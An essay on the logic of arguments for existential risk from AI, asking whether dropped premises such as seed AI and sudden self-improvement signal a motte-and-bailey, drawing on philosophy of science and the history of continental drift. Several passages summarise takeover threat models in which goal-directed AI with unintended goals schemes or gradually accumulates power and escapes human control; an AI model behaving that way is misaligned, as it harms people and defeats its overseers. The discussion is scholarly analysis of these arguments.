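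Garfinkel also found a faulty inference in the case for instrumental convergence: because most possible AI designs have some dangerous property, the AI that people build will probably have it. He applied the same reasoning to aeroplanes. If each window can be open or closed, a plane with ten windows has 1,024 possible arrangements, and all but one have at least one window open. This doesn't mean that airlines will probably fly with open windows. Counting possible designs does little to predict which one people will build when they are actively selecting for safe ones.

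The AI case is importantly different because developers can't see an AI system's goals as easily as anyone can see an open window. Garfinkel's examples show that the inference is invalid as it stands, and that it matters how well training selects for harmless goals, but they don't show that training does this well.

He was more sympathetic to the newer arguments, which dropped the discontinuity premise, but he could not assess them well because at that time they amounted to a couple of recent blog posts. He largely disagreed with the arguments that writers had worked out in detail. He told Lempel and colleagues that he would not feel comfortable advocating for millions of dollars in spending if the whole case rested on those posts.

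### The premises as a list of options

Two years later Grace wrote out the basic case for existential risk in order to list its gaps. Her outline has three premises, each of which is conditional:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes that those systems want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe.
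3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace gives several reasons for each premise. Goal-directed systems could be economically valuable, training might produce them by accident, and somewhat goal-directed systems might become more so. Safe goals seem hard to find, and it seems easy to find goals that are useful for a time but dangerous. For example, an AI whose only goal was to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to do blatant harm. Nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful AI any particular goal.

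Her third premise holds if superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, or might gradually gain control by accumulating power and resources. An intelligence explosion is one way the rapid route could happen, but an AI that is simply very good at designing technology and scheming is another. Someone who proved that an intelligence explosion is impossible would still have to address the scheming AI and the gradual route.

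This structure is the clearest example of a formerly central premise becoming optional. As Adamczewski reads Bostrom's book, a good case for gradual progress directly undermines its conclusion. The same case removes only one branch of Grace's outline, so a critic also has to show that misaligned systems would not accumulate power slowly. Whether this is a fair demand depends on how good the reasons for the slow route are. Grace supports that route in a single sentence, on the grounds that the systems' far greater intelligence would make power and resources more available to them than to people.

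Grace's own objections are largely about quantities that the abstract wording leaves out. Even if there is some pressure on AI systems to become more goal-directed, how strong it is and how much goal-directedness would lead to disaster are factual questions. The threshold for disaster lies somewhere between the goal-directedness of a rock and that of a perfect utility maximiser. If the pressure is weak and the threshold is high, nothing terrible may happen for a long time. The same problem arises with goals, because people already differ in their values, so an AI's values could presumably differ a little from any one person's without causing a catastrophe. An argument that alignment will be imperfect therefore also has to show that the imperfection will be large enough to cause one.

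### Two exceptions

One abstract premise that has lost support is that any sufficiently advanced AI will act like a utility maximiser, regardless of how people design and build it. This premise rested mainly on "coherence arguments", according to which others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. The conclusion was that a sufficiently advanced AI would not let others exploit it in this way, and so would maximise some utility function.

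Bales and colleagues report that recent critics have found the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility less straightforward than simple versions of the argument assume. Grace adds that an agent could correct an inconsistency without becoming more consistent. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, while also liking bananas and oranges equally and preferring oranges to pears. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its first three preferences still form a circle. Grace also notes that maximising utility exactly would take more computation than any physical system could manage, so real systems can only approximate it.

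How much of the premise has lasted depends on its wording. A comment in the forum discussion *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment* separates two claims. The weaker one is that a utility function would approximately describe the behaviour of powerful agents. The stronger one is that an AI will have an explicit utility function from the moment someone switches it on, and will maximise that function from then on. One reason to reject the stronger claim is that it excludes an AI that learns its values over time, but someone who rejects it can still accept the weaker claim.

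By the entailment test, "AI will maximise a utility function" is more concrete than "AI will have goals", so its decline fits the usual pattern. It looks like an exception only when compared with premises about particular machines.

Recursive self-improvement began as part of the concrete seed AI story and has returned in a broader form. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the research group Forethought uses the term "very inclusively", covering everything from cases in which humans still do almost all the work of improving AI to cases in which AI does most of it. AI companies that use their own models in research already meet this broad definition, though none of them has built a seed AI in the original sense. Someone who cites these companies as confirmation of the 2006 story is therefore confusing the broad premise with the original one.

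It's also debatable how concrete the original premise was. In an exchange with Yudkowsky published on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writings on recursive self-improvement focused too much on "a very powerful abstraction", that of optimisation applied to itself, and too little on how messy such abstractions become in the real world. The seed AI story is concrete because it specifies a particular kind of machine and course of events, but Yudkowsky's grounds for it were abstract. He had no such machine to study and reasoned from the general idea that a thing which improves things can improve itself. A vivid prediction can thus rest entirely on abstract reasoning, and when it fails, it is reasonable to ask whether the reasoning was at fault too.

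### How the choice of texts shapes the pattern

The table's marks depend on which texts it uses. In 2010, four years after drafting his chapter, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that their institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion". In that paper, the explosion is the source of the danger. If the table used the paper in place of the chapter, it would show rapid self-improvement as required at the start of the period, and the record would look much more like a retreat.

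Readers also disagree about what a single text concludes. Adamczewski takes Bostrom to conclude that an existential catastrophe is likely. Goertzel (2015), in a detailed review of Bostrom's book, takes its conclusion to be that advanced AI "poses a potentially major existential risk". The discontinuity matters much more to the first conclusion than to the second. A realistic possibility of a sudden jump would be enough to establish a potential risk, so on Goertzel's reading the mark for discontinuity would change from "required" to "mentioned".

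The same people have also made several different arguments. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's outline, collected ten arguments for existential risk from AI, listed the premises of each, and named supporters for eight. It lists Ngo as a supporter of three, including the "second species" argument, in which humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to ours would come to dominate us. This argument has no premise about unintended goals. AI Impacts lists Carlsmith as a supporter of the argument that AI will change the world too fast for people to make meaningful choices. That argument requires rapid change, although his 2022 report does not require a discontinuity.

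Academic reconstructions vary just as much. A paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, summarised in the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, reduces the case to two premises. The first is that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Loss of control is an assumption in this version, whereas Bales and colleagues have to argue for it from the usefulness of power and the systems' abilities.

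The concrete premises in the table all come from the older story, so the table can show their decline but not the arrival of new ones. One of the ten arguments that AI Impacts lists starts from the fact that developers in 2024 made AI systems by repeatedly modifying random ones in the direction of desired behaviour. This premise is at least as concrete as the premise of a seed AI, and far more prominent now than in 2008. A table with rows for neural networks and for competition between AI companies would also show new concrete premises entering the argument.

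Abstract premises also have a purely logical advantage. An author who replaces the seed AI story with one about neural networks has to change the concrete premise but can keep the abstract one, because it follows from both stories. This would be true even if both stories were badly wrong, so whether a premise's survival is any evidence of its truth is a separate question.

Very abstract premises are also compatible with very different expectations. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* begins what it calls an "ultra-minimal" argument with the premise that superintelligence is just a matter of time. *AI Survival Stories* restricts its analysis to the next few thousand years, as Svarc notes in a commentary, *Defending Alignment*. Someone who expects superintelligence in the year 4000 could accept both the premise and the time frame while rejecting nearly everything that Yudkowsky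 and Bostrom expected to happen.

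## What a motte-and-bailey is, and what it is not

A community can drop some premises and keep others without anyone in it committing a motte-and-bailey. The term describes how people handle two claims in an argument, so a critic who uses it has to show what particular people said, in what order, and under what pressure.

### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), a polemic against postmodernism. The motte of a medieval castle was a stone tower on a mound. It was dark, damp and unpleasant to live in, and the inhabitants used it only to keep the bailey, the good land around it. The bailey had little more than a ditch to protect it, which was enough to stop a few attackers. When many came, the inhabitants withdrew to the tower until the attackers gave up, then went back to the land.

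The bailey is a claim that its proponents want to hold but can defend only against light criticism. The motte is a claim they can easily defend but don't much care about. According to Shackel, a motte-and-bailey doctrine survives through "systematic vacillation" between the two.

Shackel's main example is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. If "truth" has its ordinary meaning, Foucault's claim that truth is already power is radical. Shackel argues that it also leads to absurdity. Procedures of this kind produced ancient society's belief that the sun goes round the earth, so the belief would have been true, and the sun would have gone round the earth. If "truth" just means the procedures, Foucault's claim is an unremarkable observation about institutions.

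Some readers objected that Foucault had stated his definition openly. Shackel replied in a 2014 post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that Foucault wanted readers to think he was offering a theory of truth, and that he could fall back on the definition when someone refuted the theory. Whether or not this is fair to Foucault, stating a definition protects an author from the charge of motte-and-bailey only if the author keeps to it.

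Shackel wrote the post mainly to correct people who called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a form of equivocation. Strictly speaking, he considers it neither. A fallacy is an invalid argument, but a doctrine is a body of propositions, not an argument. Equivocation means changing a term's meaning where it should stay the same. The Foucault example does this, but someone who retreats from "all politicians lie" to "some politicians lie" has made a different claim without changing the meaning of any word.

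A motte-and-bailey can lead to fallacies. The crudest is "motte, therefore bailey", in which someone presents the evidence for the safe claim as if it supported the bold one.

Shackel also holds that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) disputes this, because how defensible a claim is depends on who is defending it. One person might have a good defence of the bailey while another can only fall back on the obvious. Most philosophical positions have a secure core surrounded by guesses and suggestions, and people make progress by exploring those guesses. The fault is therefore in how people argue for a position. A motte-and-bailey doesn't prove the bailey false, since people can defend a true claim dishonestly.

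### The popular version, and theories that resist refutation

The blogger Scott Alexander helped to popularise the idea and restated it in the 2014 post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. In Alexander's version, someone makes a bold claim, then retreats to an obvious one when challenged and says they meant that all along. Once the argument is over, they return to the bold claim.

One of Alexander's examples is about people who say a "singularity" is certain to come, and define it as a time when technology is so different that nobody can now imagine it. Few would deny that technology will become very strange. But the rest of the time, he says, they use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, which is far less certain. Alexander names nobody who does this, so the example illustrates the pattern but is not evidence that any particular writer followed it.

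The philosopher Maarten Boudry treats the motte-and-bailey as one of several ways to protect a belief from refutation. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry 2011), which draws on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, describes "immunizing strategies", arguments that make a belief system more or less invulnerable to criticism and evidence. One such strategy is deflationary revision, in which believers reduce a bold claim to a modest one when the bold one becomes hard to defend. For example, after Christ failed to return in 1873–74 as Jehovah's Witnesses had expected, they argued that he had returned invisibly.

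Boudry's clearest example of the full cycle is Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design. Behe calls a biological system "irreducibly complex" if it stops working when any one part is removed, and argues that such a system could not have evolved step by step because every earlier version would have been useless. Critics reply that an earlier version could have done a different job. Behe then falls back on the claim that some systems do stop working when they lose a part, which is true but compatible with evolution. After defending this claim, he again treats irreducible complexity as a major problem for evolutionary theory.

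In this case Boudry thinks the ambiguity is built into the definition. Someone who uses such a definition could slide from one claim to the other without noticing. One reader discussing the LessWrong post *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* admits to doing this quite often in private thought, and warns that shouting "motte and bailey!" at someone who has slipped by accident will probably just make them defensive.

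### Four conditions, and four bus passengers

These accounts suggest four conditions that a charge of motte-and-bailey must meet:

1. There are two distinct claims, and the case for the weaker one does not establish the stronger one.
2. The arguer prefers the stronger claim, or uses it for something that the weaker one cannot support.
3. The arguer retreats to the weaker claim under criticism.
4. When the criticism stops, the arguer returns to the stronger claim without a better defence of it.

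None of these requires an intention to deceive. An everyday example shows how they work.

Suppose a bus company introduces a new timetable. Ana and Ben both say that it has made every journey slower and that the company should scrap it. A neighbour then shows them records in which most journeys are faster, but the number 12 is slower.

Ana admits that she was wrong. From then on she says only that some journeys are slower, and she asks the company to fix the number 12.

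Ben says he only ever meant *some* journeys. A week later, talking to people who haven't seen the records, he says every journey is slower and the company should scrap the timetable.

Two other passengers never change their minds. Carla says that every journey is slower, and Dev says that some are.

Only Ben meets all four conditions. Ana retreated but did not return, Carla never retreated, and Dev never held the stronger claim. But a bus driver who heard Carla on Monday and Dev on Tuesday might well think "the complainers" had backed down.

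Ben could legitimately have returned to his original claim if he had spent the week timing buses and found that the company's records were wrong. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* makes this exception for anyone who goes back to a claim with a real defence of it. To support the charge, a critic therefore needs at least three statements by Ben, in the right order, and must check what he learned between the last two. A reader of *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, another LessWrong post, suggests that the trick would be harder if people had to write out their arguments, because others could then see the central claim change.

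### Moves that look similar

Ana made a concession. It cost her something, because she had to give up her demand that the company scrap the timetable.

A clarification is harder to recognise, because an honest speaker and Ben may use the same words. If Dev had complained that "journeys are slower" and later explained that he meant some of them, we could check whether he did by looking at what he asked for before anyone criticised him. His explanation is believable if he only ever asked the company to fix the number 12. If he asked it to scrap the whole timetable, he was probably relying on the stronger claim.

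The unclear sentence "journeys are slower" could also be used to equivocate. Someone might argue, citing the number 12, that journeys are slower, and that a timetable that makes journeys slower should be scrapped. The evidence shows that some journeys are slower, but the conclusion needs something closer to "all". This mistake can occur within a single argument, without a critic or a retreat.

An ad hoc rescue keeps the strong claim and adds an excuse. For example, Carla might say that the company falsifies its records whenever someone asks to see them. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, calls a move ad hoc if it explains away a problem without making any independent prediction or explaining anything else. Wanting to save a theory isn't enough to make a change ad hoc. Astronomers proposed another planet to reconcile Newton's theory with the irregular orbit of Uranus, and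 their proposal led to the discovery of Neptune. By contrast, some parapsychologists explain failed experiments by saying that sceptical observers give off a force that cancels out psychic powers, an excuse that would cover almost any failure.

Boudry is especially suspicious of excuses that people use only when they need them. An astrologer might blame a failed forecast on the stars at the moment of conception, but never mention conception when a forecast based on the birth date succeeds. Ben and the astrologer both change position to suit the occasion, but only Ben temporarily gives up his bold claim.

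A critic who attacks a straw man refutes a foolish claim that the opponent doesn't hold. Alexander describes a related error, the weak man, in which the critic picks out a real but unrepresentative opponent. The bus company would make this error if most passengers agreed with Dev and it answered all their complaints by refuting Carla.

Alexander calls the weak man the mirror image of the motte-and-bailey. A critic using a weak man replaces a claim with one that is easier to attack, while Ben replaces his own claim with one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other of them indefinitely, especially if they are arguing about a vague label. Alexander advises dropping the label and debating a specific proposition, so that any change of subject is obvious.

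### When the critic invents the bailey

The philosopher Richard Chappell proposes two tests for whether a charge of motte-and-bailey is fair: whether the arguer would be satisfied if you joined them in the motte, and whether they need the bailey to meet the commitments of their view.

Chappell was responding to critics of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do good efficiently. He defends the modest claim that doing good impartially and efficiently should be one of a person's life projects. His critics treated this as a cover for the much more demanding view that impartial concern should govern everything a person does. Chappell replies that he would be satisfied if more people accepted the modest claim and acted on it. He adds that the movement's recommendations don't depend on the demanding view, since someone can choose effective charities and still give special care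 to their own children.

Chappell thinks the critics made the reverse error by taking a claim he had long defended, calling it the motte, and inventing a bailey to go with it. He also likes utilitarianism, a more ambitious moral theory, and is willing to defend it when that is the topic. Holding a bold view alongside a modest one is a fault only when an argument relies on the bold view but supports only the modest one.

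Ben fails both tests. He would not be satisfied if his neighbours agreed that some journeys were slower and offered to help him get the number 12 fixed. His demand to scrap the timetable also depends on the stronger claim.

The test of satisfaction relies partly on what people say about themselves, and someone who wanted the bailey could easily claim to be satisfied with the motte. A second test, which is easier to apply, is to look at what a person recommends and ask which claim the recommendation requires. A researcher who wants more funding to study unintended goals may need only the premise that AI systems could have them. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI might need a stronger premise, although even a small chance of extinction could be enough to justify drastic action. The second test therefore often moves the disagreement to how much risk would justify the policy.

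### When different people hold the two claims

Carla and Dev have counterparts in the debate over AI risk. MIRI's leaders consider human extinction very likely if governments do not act, while Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is much lower. A critic who reads MIRI and then Carlsmith will find a weaker claim, but neither MIRI nor Carlsmith has retreated to it.

*Against accusing people of motte and bailey* explains why the charge can be hard to answer on behalf of a group. Suppose some members always make a sensible claim, others always make a crazy one, and others alternate between the two. If a sensible member proves that they have never said anything crazy, the critic can dismiss this as the motte and correctly point to the members who alternate. Since hardly any evidence could change the critic's mind, the post recommends great caution in making the accusation.

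One reader of the post proposed allowing the charge only against a single person who shifts between the claims within one work, or across works that are meant to be consistent. Another suspected a "good cop, bad cop" arrangement when a group's moderate members benefit from the extreme ones and won't criticise them. A third proposed asking the moderates to tell their own group publicly that the extreme claim is false.

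This last test could catch someone who disowns a claim in private while letting allies spread it, but a refusal can also be innocent. Dev might be unsure whether Carla is wrong, or might not want to take the time to argue with her. Even deliberate cooperation is hard to detect. The post mentions the youth organisations of Finnish political parties, which often make more radical claims than the parties themselves. This is probably partly strategy and partly because the members are young, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

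Shackel is stricter in Practical Ethics. He agrees that claims by different people do not make a fallacy, because a fallacy has to occur in a single argument. But he regards the motte-and-bailey as a property of doctrines. People who profess the same doctrine can therefore be open to criticism even if some defend only the motte and others assert only the bailey, because the moderates help shield the true believers from criticism.

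This works only if there is a shared doctrine, such as a creed or a party manifesto. Carla and Dev share a complaint about the buses, but they have not agreed to the same set of claims. People who worry about AI share a subject and often a conclusion, but the record of their premises shows many disagreements. A critic could still apply Shackel's version to an organisation that publishes its position, by comparing what it says on different occasions.

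### Ngo's explanations for the shift

Richard Ngo wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) after attending a conference on beneficial AI that year. He had thought that the attendees' reasons for working on AI safety were aspects of one idea, but he counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept without accepting the others. They range from the original argument about AI systems that maximise a utility function, through the misuse of AI by humans, to the very general argument that AI will have a large impact on the world and that people should try to steer it.

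A conclusion with more arguments behind it is generally more likely to be true, but weak arguments are easy to invent. When a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, Ngo thought this was a warning sign of motivated reasoning, though only weak evidence. He imagines people who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built them, a comparison he credits to Beth Barnes. Some might have feared deliberate use, and others an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction, or political instability. At least one of these fears would have proved mistaken, but they would have been right to worry.

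A reader who had followed the field since its early days thought the warning was unfair to the field's founders. The reader said that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in early discussions, but nobody had written them up as clearly or emphasised them as much. For example, some people had feared from the start that competition among many AI systems would end badly.

Ngo answered that he was trying to assess the field as a whole, and offered three explanations for the shift, which could all be partly true:

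- The original proponents kept their views, but their arguments attracted newcomers who disagreed with them and developed others.
- Some of the original proponents changed their minds significantly.
- Readers had misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs, so only the emphasis changed.

None of these is a motte-and-bailey. If newcomers brought the new arguments, the case is like that of Carla and Dev, and nobody retreated. Proponents who changed their minds are like Ana, provided that they did not later go back to the old argument without a better defence. A change of emphasis would be a clarification, but this explanation deserves the most scrutiny, because Ben would also say "that was never my main point". Early texts can help to settle it. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes a path to catastrophe that needs no sudden jump, which supports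 the claim that he did not rely on one, but his institute's 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion is evidence against it.

Another participant suggested why the emphasis might have changed. People once thought that an AI would need many separate abilities to take over the world, so they looked for a process, such as self-improvement, that could supply them. The successes of narrow AI systems made it more plausible that developers could build all the necessary abilities themselves, which made self-improvement less important to the argument. This would be an honest reason to drop a premise, as long as the evidence about narrow systems supports this more direct route.

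Ngo and the first reader also disagreed about how much the shift should count against the field. Ngo thought that new arguments from newcomers, or changes of mind among the founders, would be weak evidence that AI safety was less important. The reader replied that even an important field would see some of this, and the amount was about what one would expect. Ngo said he had found more disagreement than he had assumed, which might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

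They could both be right, because they started from different expectations. Someone who thought the early arguments were nearly flawless should lose some confidence on learning how many people had switched to other arguments, while someone who expected a young field to revise its arguments has less reason to. The shift doesn't show bad faith in either case. Ngo later revised the list and came to see most of its arguments as facets of one, the "second species" comparison with humans and other animals.

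### Drawing support from one claim and policy from another

A community can still mislead people even when none of its members has retreated. Suppose Carla and Dev start a passengers' association, and 500 people sign its petition saying that some journeys have become slower. Only 60 of them want the company to scrap the timetable, but the association tells newspapers that 500 passengers support its campaign to scrap it. People signed in support of Dev's claim, while the case for scrapping the timetable depends on Carla's. The effect is much the same as if Ben had written the petition, although he isn't involved.

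*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* favours getting many people to agree on simple statements about the danger of superintelligence, but accepts that sceptics may reasonably fear what policies will follow once they agree. Even if the people who draft a statement are careful, others will use it less carefully. The post therefore advises anyone who proposes a simple statement to make their larger position clear. It credits MIRI with generally doing so, for example by saying openly that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, but says other groups have not always been as clear.

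One commenter defends a looser standard. The commenter thinks it would be a good idea to tell television viewers that various people they like oppose building superintelligence, alongside the warning that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. In the commenter's view, the broadcast need not mention that some of those people do not accept the warning, but it should not falsely state that they do.

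This differs from the passengers' petition because the people in the broadcast do support the policy, and a coalition can legitimately support one policy for several reasons. In Ngo's imagined movement against nuclear weapons, those who feared accidents and those who feared deliberate use could honestly have signed the same treaty. But even though each sentence in the broadcast would be true, viewers would be wrong about what these people believe. They would think the warning was more widely accepted than it is, and might adopt it for that reason.

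## When dropping a detail is legitimate

Scientists often face the same problem as the engineer whose bolt turned out to be sound. They find that part of a theory is false and have to work out whether the rest depends on it. Philosophers of science have studied how they do this, and their work suggests four tests that also apply to arguments about AI.

### Results that survive a change of model

Every mathematical model of an animal population contains false simplifications. Levins (1966) pointed out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that this makes it hard to tell whether a result depends on the essentials of the model or on the simplifications. His remedy was to use several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to the same result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call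 this method robustness analysis.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example about predators and prey. In the simplest model, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the rate at which the prey would multiply if there were no predators, and m is the rate at which predators die. The other two constants describe how efficiently predators catch prey (a) and turn them into more predators (b). Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average size of each population:

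P = r/a and V = m/(ab).

Suppose a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills both species, which lowers r and raises m. The average number of predators then falls and the average number of prey rises, a result biologists call the Volterra principle. For example, if r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, there are on average 10 predators and 10 prey. If spraying changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, there will be 8 predators and 14 prey. If the prey are the pests, spraying makes the farmer's problem worse.

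In the same model, both populations also rise and fall in regular cycles forever. This result depends on the model's false assumption that the land can support unlimited prey. When Weisberg adds a limit, the endless cycles disappear, but the Volterra principle still holds. It also holds in a third model, which limits how fast each predator can catch prey.

Weisberg's first step is to find a result that the models share, and the second is to find the structure that produces it in every model. Here, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. The third step is to state this as a claim about real animals: if a population has this structure, and other things are equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey. The last step is to find out what would stop the structure from producing that result.

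Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that if all the models are false, their agreement is no evidence that the shared result is true. Weisberg replied that the method identifies an "if ... then" statement, which we trust because this kind of mathematics has described populations successfully in the past. Applying the statement to real animals still requires showing that the animals have the structure and that nothing else interferes.

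Someone who drops the seed AI could similarly argue that the danger does not depend on it. Several stories about different kinds of machine end with people losing control, perhaps because each involves a very capable system with unintended goals. But the agreement between the stories does not show that real AI systems will be very capable and have unintended goals.

Having several arguments for a conclusion helps if they are independent, as Wimsatt (1981) shows with a calculation in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. If an argument has ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With three such arguments whose errors are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. If critics refute one of them, the chance that the other two both fail is 16 percent, which is still much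 lower than the 40 percent chance that a single argument fails.

It is easy to overestimate how independent models are of one another. Wimsatt's example is group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of animals over others. Biologists had built many mathematical models of it, and nearly all of them implied that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm opposing selection among individuals. When Wade re-examined twelve of the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so their preferences don't explain the shared mistake.

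The stories about AI could have the same weakness. A seed AI, a scheming neural network and a gradual takeover of the economy are different routes to catastrophe, but all three may assume that AI systems will pursue goals persistently over long periods. If they do, a mistake about that would undermine all three.

### Finding out what a proof used

Mathematicians can check exactly which assumptions a conclusion depends on, so their subject provides the clearest examples. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a teacher and pupils discussing a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

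V − E + F = 2.

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat, so that the total should now be 1. Then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. Finally, remove the triangles one by one, in an order that keeps the total the same, until one is left. A triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

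A pupil then produces a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which V − E + F is 0.

One response is to deny that the picture frame is a polyhedron. A pupil called Delta does this with each new counterexample by changing the definition, which Lakatos calls "monster-barring". Another pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any solid for which the formula holds. Nobody could then refute the formula, but it would no longer contain any information about solids.

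In the sequel, *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta limits the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher calls this playing for safety. Beta has not examined the proof, so there could still be exceptions among convex solids, and the limit may exclude many solids that fit the formula. An L-shaped block, for instance, is not convex, but its 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces fit the formula, since 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

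The teacher prefers to find the step at which the proof fails. The picture frame can't be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the theorem should cover only solids that can. The next counterexample, a small cube sitting on a larger one, passes this test, but its total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The proof fails at the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube, because a single diagonal across the ring does not cut it into two pieces. So the teacher adds a second condition, that any diagonal across a face must divide it in two.

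Beta's word "convex" is unnecessary because the proof uses only the two properties that the teacher has identified. The L-shaped block has both, though it isn't convex. Replacing "convex" with these properties makes the theorem more general and no less exact.

Arguments outside mathematics seldom list all their steps. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that when a counterexample refutes a theorem's conclusion but none of its stated premises, Lakatos infers that there is a hidden premise, which must be stated and added to the theorem as a condition. A critic can expose a hidden premise in an argument about AI in the same way, by describing a situation in which every stated premise is true but no catastrophe follows.

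Lakatos later applied similar ideas to research programmes, in which scientists keep a core of claims and revise the assumptions around it. He called a revision progressive if it made new predictions and at least some of them came true. A programme degenerates when its revisions only explain known facts. The proposal that led astronomers to Neptune was progressive by this standard.

### Working parts and idle parts

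Scientific realists believe that our most successful theories are at least roughly true. A standard objection is that many earlier theories were also successful but turned out to be false. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos reply that the success came from the parts of those theories that later scientists kept. For example, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light led to the surprising and correct prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. Fresnel believed that light consisted of vibrations in a material substance called the ether, which physicists no longer think exists. On this realist view, the claim that the ether was material contributed nothing to the theory's success.

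A proponent of the argument for AI risk might likewise maintain that it depended only on the abstract premises and never needed the seed AI. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), the philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that people decide which parts of a theory were essential only once they know which parts have survived. The best scientists of the time often thought that parts science later discarded were indispensable. James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some material substance on the way. The biologist August Weismann argued that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they could not develop differently. Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a special fluid.

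In an earlier paper, *No Refuge for Realism* (2002), Stanford therefore asks for a way to identify the idle parts of a theory in advance. Without one, people can call any part idle as soon as it fails.

Stanford's examples should make both sides of the AI dispute cautious. A proponent's claim that the seed AI was never necessary is little evidence if it was made after the idea went out of fashion. An old passage calling the seed AI crucial does not settle the matter either, because a proponent can be sincerely wrong about what a theory needs, as Maxwell was about his own. One has to examine the argument itself, preferably in a version written before the detail failed. Yudkowsky's 2006 description of a catastrophe without a sudden jump is useful because it was written before then.

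### Continental drift without Wegener's forces

In a 1915 book, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. One of his arguments came from ancient climates. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, traces of an ice age about 280 million years ago are scattered over almost half the Earth, including the hottest deserts. When Wegener and the climatologist Wladimir Köppen plotted these traces on a map of the continents in their earlier positions, they clustered around the South Pole.

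According to Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics*, Wegener also suggested two forces that could have moved the continents. One came from the Earth's rotation and was supposed to push them from the pole towards the equator. The other was the gravitational pull of the sun and moon, which was supposed to drag the Americas westward. Both forces were orders of magnitude too weak, according to Scientus' *Wegener Continental Drift*.

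Wegener could give up both of these forces and keep his case for drift, because the traces of ice would cluster around the pole on his map whatever had moved the continents. Scientus reports that Wegener knew he lacked a mechanism but thought the evidence justified further discussion.

This made the hypothesis reasonable to keep, but not well established. According to the physicist James Trefil, the two main objections at the time were that nobody could think of a mechanism and that it was doubtful whether the data supported Wegener. At a conference in New York in 1926, leading experts attacked every line of evidence for drift, and Discover Magazine's *Continental Drift* considers many of their criticisms valid, especially those of the proposed forces. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, doubts that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, and argues that they were ready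 for a new theory. Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy* recounts that scientists remained divided while nobody could measure the movement or settle the disputes over the evidence.

New evidence came from rocks that preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed, which lets geologists work out how far from the equator the rocks were then. Geologists also discovered that new ocean floor forms along undersea ridges and spreads outwards. These findings led to plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates that carry the continents with them. Nobody had shown that the forces Wegener proposed could move continents, but the ideas behind his theory gained acceptance in the 1960s with these advances, according to EBSCO's *Wegener Proposes the Theory of Continental Drift*.

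A geologist in 1930 could therefore reasonably have said, "The continents have probably moved, but I don't know how," but would not have been justified in being as confident as a geologist in 1970. Chester Longwell, a Yale geologist who had opposed drift since the 1920s, remarked in 1968 that its supporters might have been right but had based most of their case "on the wrong reasons". The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) reads some resentment into the remark. Longwell's criticism is fair when applied to the forces Wegener proposed, but not when applied to his evidence from ancient climates.

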